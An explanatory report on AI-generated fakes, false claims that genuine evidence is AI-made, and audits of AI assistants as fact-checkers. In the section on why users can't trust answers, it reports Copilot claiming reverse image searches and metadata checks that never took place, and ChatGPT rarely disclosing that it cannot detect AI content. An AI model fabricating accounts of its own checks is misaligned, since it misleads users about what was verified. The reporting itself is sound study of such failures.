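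A numerical example, which is not from the paper, shows how this works. Suppose a reader gets news from a newspaper whose errors have a variance of 1 and a social media feed whose errors have a variance of 3. If the errors are independent, she is most accurate when she weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives the newspaper 75% of the weight. Fakes then add 4 to the feed's variance.

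| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| After, if the newspaper keeps out none of the new noise (α = 1) | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| After, if it keeps out three-quarters (α = 0.25) | 2 | 7 | 78% |

In the last row, the newspaper is twice as noisy as it used to be. The reader is right to rely on it more even though she trusts it less, because the feed has deteriorated further. With these numbers, the newspaper gains weight only if it keeps out more than two-thirds of the new noise, so being slightly better than the feed at keeping out fakes is not enough. Campante and colleagues quote a Süddeutsche Zeitung slogan that appeals to this kind of advantage: "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated."

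The model fits the German results, and it could also explain why people in the Reuters Institute's surveys still trust familiar brands while trusting the news less. But it rests on the assumption that readers still want accurate information enough to spend time on it, so it doesn't cover apathetic people, who have stopped choosing between sources. In the last row of the table, even the best combination of the two sources is about twice as noisy as it was before the fakes. A reader who had barely thought the news worth her time might now drop both.

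### How far the German result applies

People who subscribe to a serious newspaper are among the least likely to drop the news. About 94% of those who took the quizzes were subscribers, nearly half were 60 or older, and their average trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.9 out of 3. After a worrying quiz, they could open the app of a newspaper they trusted and had already paid for. A person who trusts no newspaper would have had no obvious source to turn to.

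The quarter of participants who used the site least are a better guide to such people, and the AI quiz did not detectably raise their visits. Visits rose by about 2% among the quarter who used the site most, but the experiment can't establish that awareness of fakes helps only committed readers. The lightest readers visited about once every three days, so a 2.5% increase would have meant less than one extra visit per person in three months. The estimate for this group is too imprecise to detect such a change, since it is consistent with a rise or a fall of around 20%. It is therefore only weak evidence that they did not respond to the quiz or that they did not give up.

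The trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), included a plan to compare heavy and light users but no prediction of which would respond more. It did not mention political interest, although some of the clearest results came from readers less interested in politics. Their visits rose by about 3%, and they looked at more political and economic news. The increase was smaller among readers more interested in politics and could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups.

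The newspaper also recorded only what people did on its own site. Readers who opened it more often may have read less news elsewhere, and so made no more effort overall to find the truth. The experiment also didn't record whether anyone checked a suspicious picture. But reading a trusted paper is a sensible substitute for checking pictures one by one, so the result still counts against the idea that failing to recognise fakes makes people withdraw.

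In February 2026, about a year after the quizzes, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that concern was no higher among those who had taken the AI quiz. The margin of error rules out a lasting effect as large as the original one. They found no detectable effect on trust either, but the sample could hardly have revealed one, because almost everyone in it gave Süddeutsche Zeitung the top rating (the average was 2.997 out of 3).

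A larger trial with the same newspaper began in autumn 2025 and ended that October. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the researchers planned to include about 100,000 subscribers and later raised the number to 150,000. A third of them received a link to an article with a quiz on AI-generated videos, which explained after each question what to look for. Another third received a link to an unrelated article, and the rest received no email. The main outcomes are again visits and subscriptions. The registry lists no results from this trial, and neither does the July 2026 presentation of the first experiment.

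Those results would be valuable because the first quiz mainly showed people that they could not recognise AI pictures, while the second was also meant to teach them to recognise AI videos. If confidence in a skill makes people rely less on a trusted source, the second quiz might increase their reading less than the first did. But it might increase their reading more if they are grateful for the lesson. To find out whether the lesson worked, the researchers would also have to test people on new videos.

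### When readers suspect the outlet itself

Süddeutsche Zeitung benefited from fakes that readers associated with other people, but an outlet may fare worse if readers think it is publishing AI-generated pictures itself. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, the British experiment in which so many people mistook a real photograph for an AI image. They showed 2,870 adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. The article came with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched picture generated by DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line under the picture giving its source. Participants then decided whether to receive the website's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

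| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a caption saying whether the picture was real or AI-generated, people called the real photograph AI-generated slightly more often than the AI image, so their discernment (d′) was about zero. With the caption, d′ rose only to about 0.2. People spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, but most evidently paid little attention to the caption. The question had no "unsure" option, so some of the 47% who called the real photograph AI-generated were probably guessing.

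Demand for the newsletter hardly differed between the groups. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects above about eight percentage points, but not smaller ones like those in Germany.

What people believed about the picture was more strongly linked to their choice. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but this comparison can't establish that, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs and participants reported them after deciding about the newsletter. Someone who disliked the website or the article might have turned down the newsletter and also assumed the picture was AI-generated.

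The researchers also report that the AI image raised demand by about ten points among people who misjudged the picture and lowered it by about ten points among people who judged it correctly. Both results reflect the same gap between people who thought their picture was real and people who thought it was AI-generated, so they aren't additional evidence. Among people who misjudged, those who saw the AI image thought it was real, and those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Among people who judged correctly, the reverse was true.

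The label provides a cleaner test because the researchers did assign it at random. It led more people to think the AI image was AI-generated, so Adena and colleagues could estimate the effect of that belief separately from people's prior opinions. People whom the label persuaded rated the website's quality lower. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

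If the lower ratings are right, they fit the German model. An outlet gains from the spread of fakes only while readers think it is better than its rivals at keeping fakes out, and a picture that seems AI-generated suggests that it is not. Even a careful outlet may suffer, because many readers mistake its genuine photographs for fakes. But a reader who turns down a newsletter for this reason is still choosing sources by their accuracy.

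## Documented cases of real evidence dismissed as fake

On 7 August 2024, Kamala Harris held a rally at Detroit's airport during her presidential campaign against Donald Trump. Four days later, Trump falsely claimed on his social network that nobody had been there and that her campaign had used AI to create the crowd shown in photographs. Thousands of people had attended and news crews had filmed them, so reporters could refute him within a day without forensic work. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) point out in *Deepest Fakes*, a law review article, that deepfakes made news in that election even when there were none.

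Trump stood to gain if voters thought his rival was less popular than she was, though unlike the mayor with the envelope, he was not answering an accusation. He may also have believed what he wrote. His election win three months later is not evidence that anyone agreed with him about the crowd.

In September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said AI had probably made it, although his press office had already explained that a contractor was doing maintenance. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

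Both claims were easy to refute because people with direct knowledge of the events were free to talk to reporters. Such claims are harder to refute in a war, where few outsiders can reach the scene and each side has reasons to lie.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US president and opponents of the Iranian government later called different pieces of the evidence AI-generated.

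Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. The accounts had some reason for suspicion, since the Iranian state has lied for decades about its own violence. But their mistake harmed the bereaved families, who had to prove that their children were dead.

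Trump's suggestion about AI came much later, after he had tried several other explanations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Missiles hit the school |
| 7 March | Trump says that Iran did it |
| 8 March | An Iranian news agency releases a seven-second video of a missile hitting the compound beside the school |
| 9 March | News organisations report that the video appears authentic |
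| 24 June | Trump says that nobody may ever know who was at fault |
| 14 July | Trump suggests that photographs of missile fragments at the school are AI-made |

On 7 March, Trump blamed Iran for the bombing of an Iranian girls' school but offered no evidence, according to CBS News' *Trump says he believes bombing of Iranian girls' school* (2026). A video released the next day appeared to show a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States, among the countries in the war, was known to have. The Irish Times' *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026) reported on 9 March that The New York Times had verified the video.

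Brumfiel (2026), in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, describes how NPR checked the same footage. The research group Bellingcat had already identified the filming location. NPR placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street, and matched the sign at a clinic's entrance and many other details to what it knew about the compound. Brumfiel adds that AI videos of the war typically lacked location-specific details, except when they showed famous landmarks, and often got the physics of explosions wrong.

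The argument from physics depends on the flaws of video generators in March 2026, so it will weaken as they improve. The match with the building site should stay useful for longer, because a forger would have to know what an obscure street in Minab looked like that month. But investigators also need independent pictures to compare a video with, and these have become scarcer. NPR had used images from the satellite company Planet to show that the strike had hit several buildings. In April, Planet stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East, according to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

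*Trump Still Won't Admit the US Is Responsible for the Minab School Massacre* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that when a Fox News interviewer asked Trump in July about photographs of missile fragments, he replied that they could be AI-generated. A better reason for caution was that, even if the photographs were genuine, someone could have moved the fragments before photographing them. Iranian state media had posted the photographs. *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* (2026), a note from OSMP, an online archive of munition images, records that The New York Times could not confirm where the fragments were found, although their serial numbers fitted the US Defense Department's labelling.

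The case against the United States did not depend on those photographs. By March, according to PolitiFact, Bellingcat and three news organisations had analysed satellite images, verified videos and US statements about where American forces were, and concluded that the United States probably carried out the attack. Reuters reported that month that an initial US military inquiry had also found US forces likely responsible. In July, Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture published their own analysis. One of the group's researchers said in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) that footage of a second wave of strikes showed the profile of a Tomahawk missile.

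Outsiders authenticated the main video in about a day, four months before Trump mentioned AI, but official confirmation took much longer. Sources told CNN that US officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. Yet Pamuk and Singh (2026) reported in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* that the Pentagon had still not acknowledged any preliminary findings in late June. When Democrats in Congress asked for the inquiry's release in July, Trump would not say whether the public would ever see it, Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*. A voter waiting for official confirmation might reasonably have remained unsure for months, whatever she thought of the images.

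In the same interview, Trump said, "I don't think anybody will ever be able to say what happened there." This resembles the uncertainty denial that Schiff and colleagues tested. It also goes further than calling a photograph fake, which may still leave people looking for better evidence, because anyone who believes that nobody will ever know what happened has no reason to look. Of the things politicians say, remarks like this are probably the most likely to encourage epistemic apathy, even when they don't mention AI.

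### Accusations from strangers

Sometimes the people who dismiss genuine material have nothing to gain. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, who went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. AI image generators used to produce text like that, but it also appears on cheap textiles whose manufacturers use English as decoration. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was a real person.

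In 2024, people wrongly claimed that a British parliamentary candidate was AI-generated. Many people online also dismissed a video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop as fake, despite signs that it was authentic.

These accusers were wrong but not apathetic, because someone who examines the stitching on a stranger's blanket is trying to find the truth. She has poor discernment and too much confidence in a clue she probably read about in an article on spotting fakes. Such clues also go out of date. A member of the Associated Press's fact-checking team told Digiday, for *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*, that old signs such as extra fingers have disappeared.

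### What it takes to prove a recording real

Proving that a recording is genuine is harder than proving that it is fake, because one impossible detail can expose a forgery but no single ordinary detail can establish authenticity. Wojciak and anlen (2025) describe this problem in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, drawing on their work at WITNESS, whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force connects journalists and human rights workers with forensic experts.

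One of its cases was a leaked WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia, apparently discussed disrupting the country's 2025 elections. The experts had only a recording of the leaked file playing on another device, and each such copy removes some of the traces that detection software looks for. Background noise and overlapping voices also make the software less reliable, and its training data included little Bolivian Spanish. A linguist and native Spanish speaker helped settle the question by identifying speech rhythms and grammatical features that supported the recording's authenticity.

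Even a perfect AI detector would not have been enough, because a recording made without AI might still feature a human impersonator. Experts can compare the voice with authentic samples of the speaker. In another Bolivian case, about an influential businessman, one team cloned his voice with AI and compared the clone with the leaked audio. Such comparisons require expertise and plenty of genuine recordings, which exist for former presidents but often not for town mayors.

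Many tools for detecting fake video rely on faces, so they are of little use for footage of explosions and fires, the things people usually film in a war.

WITNESS (2026) told the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, that a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana had claimed that an authentic recording of his campaign speech was doctored. It argued that genuine recordings are especially easy to discredit because methods for detecting fake audio are weak. Listeners cannot reliably tell real audio from fake, and audio has no street signs or buildings that an investigator could match to a location.

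People can also disagree about what authenticated footage shows. Abu-Fadel recounts how, after an explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City in October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Recordings in court

Courts can put the burden of proof back on the person who casts doubt on evidence. In a California lawsuit over the death of a Tesla driver, the family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about a 2016 interview in which he said the company's cars could drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was often the subject of deepfakes. Musk had given the interview on stage at a conference. In April 2023 the judge called the argument deeply troubling, because it would let famous people avoid responsibility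 for anything they said in public, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about his statements.

This is an easy way to authenticate a recording, since the speaker is the best person to say whether he spoke the words, and he risks a penalty if he lies. It works only where someone can compel an answer, and no reporter could have made Trump testify about the crowd in Detroit.

Diamantis and colleagues are optimistic about courts for a more general reason. They assume the worst case, which they call "deepest fakes", meaning forgeries that cost nothing to make and that no test can distinguish from genuine recordings. They argue that courts have long coped with such evidence, because witnesses can lie and painters can paint what never happened. Each side attacks the other's evidence, and jurors judge a recording by its context, such as who made it and whether it fits the other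 evidence. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to get better at judging recordings as they learn not to trust them automatically. They also think that whatever solves the problem in court could solve it elsewhere.

The argument about courts is persuasive, but its extension to the rest of society is weaker. A juror has to sit through the evidence and reach a verdict, and the opposing parties pay to find the flaws in each other's case. Someone who sees a video on her phone has no such help and can scroll on. Jurors can't easily give up on working out what is true, so a theory of how they cope explains little about epistemic apathy.

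Courts can also wrongly reject real evidence. An article in Just Security warns that investigators who are too cautious about deepfakes may exclude important evidence, although relying on a fake could discredit a whole trial. In the country of Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video presented as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters. Experts from the group WITNESS found that the tool had reacted to some blurring and to a red circle an editor had drawn around a key area. A court that relied on the tool alone might have thrown out real footage.

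### How often it happens

About a third of the cases that people send to the WITNESS group involve authentic material that somebody has falsely labelled as AI-generated. This is the best available count, but WITNESS has described these cases in different ways. Its May 2026 submission attributed the false labels to "political actors or confused audiences". Two months earlier, a WITNESS discussion of humanitarian work described the same share as people flatly denying that an event occurred and leaving human rights and aid organisations to prove that it did. Only deliberate denials produce a liar's dividend in the usual sense, and WITNESS did not say in either description how many of the false labels were deliberate rather than mistaken.

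The group receives only cases that journalists and fact-checkers found suspicious and could not resolve themselves, so the figure does not mean that people doubt a third of genuine recordings. Even for such cases, blanket suspicion is a poor rule, because a person who dismissed everything sent to the group would be wrong about at least one case in three.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead counts false content generated by AI. By October 2026 this made up nearly a quarter of everything it fact-checked, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). In *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), Full Fact said it had suspected AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, though it did not present this as a rigorous count.

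These numbers show why a false denial sounds more plausible than it used to, but they do not measure how often people make one. They also do not measure how much of what people see is fake, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful or harmful. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If he is right, the calculation in the section on theories implies that guessing is now least reliable and an accurate check is most useful.

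Much of the AI content that Full Fact sees may do little harm by itself. Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026.

| Assessment in Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a substantively false or misleading impression | 94 | 83.9% |
| Could contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest or fraud | 46 | 41.1% |
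| Had little or no potential for such harm | 66 | 58.9% |

The report argues that each of the 94 misleading items gave the public another reason to distrust information. That is plausible, but the researchers assessed the items, not the people who saw them, and they did not choose the items to be representative.

### What the public came to believe

These cases include almost no data on what people believed. The closest data for Minab come from a poll in Napolitan News Service's *Disapproval Spikes on Iran After Findings of Iranian School Bombing* (2026), which found that disapproval of the attacks on Iran rose by five points, to 55%, in the two days after news that an initial investigation had found the United States at fault. If the finding caused the rise, at least some Americans were still paying attention to evidence. But the poll came four months before Trump's remark about AI, and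 its published result concerns support for the war, not belief in the images. To learn whether the remark changed anyone's mind, a pollster would have had to ask the same people before and after it whether the photographs were real.

Alimardani and Rigot offer no survey data, but they write that during the attacks of June 2025, parts of Iran's population assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing the deaths, until they saw the consequences themselves. Israel's evacuation warnings described the areas at risk vaguely or inaccurately, or arrived in the middle of the night during an internet blackout, and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside official messages. Residents of Tehran tried to work out which warnings were real. They had good reason to doubt what they were reading, and that doubt was dangerous, but it was not apathy, because their safety depended on finding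 out what was true.

Cases like these also give a distorted picture of how often false denials work, because a denial is documented as false only after someone has authenticated the recording. Suppose politicians make 100 false denials and half of them convince the public. If journalists expose 90% of the unconvincing denials but only 10% of the convincing ones, the documented cases will include 45 failures and five successes. A researcher relying on those cases would conclude that false denials work 10% of the time rather than 50%. The cases could instead exaggerate how often denials work if journalists preferred to write about ones that had fooled many people.

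The record is even less representative because famous cases get more scrutiny. Several of the world's best-equipped newsrooms examined the Minab video within days. If the woman's mayor falsely called a video of himself a deepfake, perhaps one local reporter would look into it, and the town might never find out. His denial would then be missing from any list of cases, whether or not it had saved his career.

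Such a list would also leave out anyone who saw the photograph of the graves, decided there was no way to know whether it was real, and scrolled on.

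## How deployed AI assistants perform as judges of truth, and how users respond

Someone who doubts a photograph can now ask an AI assistant about it. On X, people do this by replying to a post and tagging Grok, the platform's own assistant, often with the words "is this true?". Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who had given up on the truth would have little reason to send these requests, but each one takes only a few seconds, so the count is mainly evidence that people will check when checking takes little effort.

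Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such queries to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. If a query is a sign of doubt, as Wack and Warren assume, users doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. An assistant could relieve doubt about the accurate posts, but only if it is usually right. Few other systems try to do this. X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, Community Notes, for example, does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate.

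### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 questions. In the BBC's part of the study, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

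Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, so the 45% figure does not mean that 45% were wrong. The four assistants' rates of significant accuracy problems ranged from 18% to 22%. The most common fault was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link that did not support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since they compete with the assistants for audiences and were asking regulators to act.

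The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-assessed answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. Gemini's accuracy improved the most, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not improve. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the newer results below come from other groups, which used different methods.

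In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. The test ran for two weeks in February 2026, and each day's questions were about that day's BBC stories. They also gave four of the models questions containing one small error, such as a wrong name, that someone misremembering a story might make.

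| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested |

Suzgun and colleagues say the best earlier systems scored roughly 70% to 80% on comparable tests, so the first column shows progress. But the models could choose from five options, which raised their scores. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average, and by 11 to 13 for the best models. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89% to 91%).

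The questions in the second column are closer to what a confused person would ask. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that noticing a false premise did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway.

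Assistants are also fairly good at rejecting state propaganda. In July 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed less often than the first page of search results, although the AI summaries that some search engines put above their results failed more often. A year earlier, NewsGuard had found falsehoods in 35% of chatbots' answers on average, according to Euronews (2025). The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so they are only weak evidence of improvement.

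On ordinary social media posts, Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agree with one another. Wack and Warren report that in research by Renault and colleagues, Grok-3 agreed with a professional on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the professionals agreed with one another on 59.3%. Because the professionals disagreed so often, matching their agreement rate is not a demanding standard.

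### Judging pictures and videos

Assistants do much worse when people ask whether a picture or video is real. These questions made up only about 5% of the answered queries in Wack and Warren's sample, but the woman's question about the mayor's video would be one of them.

In 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbot models ten genuine news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Every model called at least one of the photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 was best at tracing the photographs but fully identified just over a quarter of them.

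Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested whether chatbots could identify fake videos. They made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. They asked the chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. The table shows how often each chatbot failed to identify the videos as fake, counting refusals to answer as failures.

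| | Watermark removed | Watermark visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, the models tested were presumably Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". The chatbot disclosed this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests.

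Neither audit measured discernment, because the Tow Center used only genuine photographs and NewsGuard used only fake videos. An assistant that called everything real would have made no mistakes about authenticity in the first test and failed the second completely. Suppose an assistant calls nearly everything real, including 95% of genuine videos and 90% of fakes, and the woman thinks that 30% of political videos are fake. If it says the mayor's video is real, her confidence that it is real should rise only from 70% to 71%. If it says the video is fake, the video is still slightly more likely to be real (54%). The assistant, like the 60% accurate check in the section on theories, isn't worth consulting.

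Assistants are better at identifying AI-generated images when they have a specific marker to look for. In November 2025, AFP (2025) reported that Gemini had called a fake protest image authentic even though Gemini had generated it. By January, Gemini recognised all five images that NewsGuard gave it from Google's own generator, with the visible watermarks removed. Google puts an invisible mark in such images, and the Gemini app can check for it. The check covers only Google's content, and people rarely know which company's software made a picture they come across online. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a test of AI models as detectors of fake faces, also found that their accuracy depended on which generator had produced the image.

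### The Glasgow fire and other mistakes

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact asked assistants about claims just before publishing their own fact-checks. One claim was about a genuine video of a fire near Glasgow Central station.

| Assistant | What it said the video showed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | An Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv |
| ChatGPT 5 | A residential building on fire in Tel Aviv, in footage first posted on 26 October 2024 |
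| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old footage from October 2024 |

A person who asked all three would have received three different wrong answers. ChatGPT's was probably the most convincing, because it named a street and the Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first, the kind of details a careful check would turn up.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model that Full Fact tested in the trial, also wrongly called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. It repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published a correction. Grok has also misdated a genuine video from London's Metropolitan Police, saying that the crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally was at an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. Anyone who believed this would have concluded that the police were passing off old footage as new.

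Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, six of them after it had published its corrections. The charity did not say how many answers it had checked, and it asked only about claims that already looked doubtful, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. In most of the errors involving fakes, the assistants called them real. The UAE footage was the only genuine item on the list that an assistant called AI-generated, so assistants may mistake real material for fake less often than the Tow Center's results suggest.

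Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar point about the developer channel. These objections are reasonable if the trial is meant to measure what ordinary users see. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the assistant could already find published fact-checks. The retest is therefore weak evidence of what a user would have been told in the first few hours, when a wrong answer is most likely to mislead people.

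### Why users can't tell which answers to trust

Most of the models in the Tow Center's test described the picture in words and searched for that description, which could fit many other photographs. A reverse image search compares the picture itself with stored copies. Grok identified the location of a photograph of floods in Valencia as Venice, Italy, based on the words "Venice Beach" on a shirt. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated, on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets.

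Some of the checks that assistants reported never took place. Copilot claimed to have run a photograph through three image search engines, read its metadata and looked it up in US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. The picture showed the aftermath of an earthquake in Myanmar, and the file contained no such metadata. Users can't tell from such an answer whether the assistant checked anything.

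A model that judges a picture by its appearance can also mistake the qualities of a good fake for signs of authenticity. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), which tested AI models on synthetic images, found that they relied too heavily on tidy lettering, plausible layouts and realistic camera effects. The models were highly confident in some of these wrong verdicts.

For news questions, the main problem is finding the right source. Failure to find relevant material caused 39% of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' study, and another 33% came from relying on a related source that gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one model answered 10% because it had found an English-language website that gave a range of 10% to 12%. An answer like this can look well sourced, giving the user no reason to suspect that it came from the wrong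 page.

Assistants also rarely decline to answer. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Cautious wording is also an unreliable sign of error, because models in the Tow Center's test often hedged correct answers and stated wrong ones with certainty.

An AI assistant can give a different verdict when asked again. Some models in the Tow Center's test called a downloaded photograph AI-generated but a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the charity Full Fact, tested leading chatbots with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as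 current, and a few were clearly inconsistent.

Comparing assistants' answers is of limited help. Suppose two assistants are each right about 80% of true-or-false claims and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of claims, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. On the other 32%, the user gets two confident answers and no reason to prefer either. In practice, assistants also make the same mistakes. Four of the models in Full Fact's trial classified an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real, so a user who compared those four would have gained false confidence.

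### What users do after an error

Users have to notice a chatbot's mistake before it can change their behaviour. Suzgun and colleagues report that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots say they have seen information there that they thought was inaccurate, and about a third find it difficult to tell what is true. But a survey of current users leaves out people who stopped using chatbots after a bad answer, as well as errors that nobody noticed.

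People might respond to an error by checking elsewhere, but Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. On X, only 30% of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. Even when an answer like this is correct, it gives the user no practice in finding things out, and in the revised theory of helplessness, the experience of successful checking protects people.

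Users who do look for a second opinion may turn to AI image detectors. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of these tools on 15 genuine images related to the Iran war and two edited versions of each. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. ScamAI labelled six of the 15 genuine images AI-generated but caught 12 of the 15 edited to change their meaning. Sightengine made no mistakes on the genuine images but caught only five of those 15 edited images. Part of the difference is response bias, since ScamAI tended to answer "fake" and Sightengine "real". A user who compared the tools might reasonably conclude that nobody can tell whether an image is real.

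People may also blame the news outlet for an AI assistant's mistakes. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. An assistant's mistake could lower trust in an accurate newspaper, which might be the best place to check the assistant's next answer. But the question was hypothetical and concerned trust in a source, not willingness to look for the truth.

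The classic research on people abandoning a tool after it makes a mistake is older than these assistants. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do on their course. Participants chose whether to tie their bonus pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

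Participants in those experiments learned the correct outcomes, but someone who asks an AI assistant about a video often never does, and mistakes she hasn't noticed can't make her averse to the tool. A few bad answers therefore might not drive people away from AI assistants. The opposite problem is overtrust. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, describes how people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

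Aversion is also different from apathy. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants still had to produce a forecast, and those who rejected the model relied on a person instead, often themselves. Someone who replaces Grok with another source might become better or worse informed. NPR's results suggest that someone who switched to a search engine to check state propaganda would be somewhat more likely to find only the false version.

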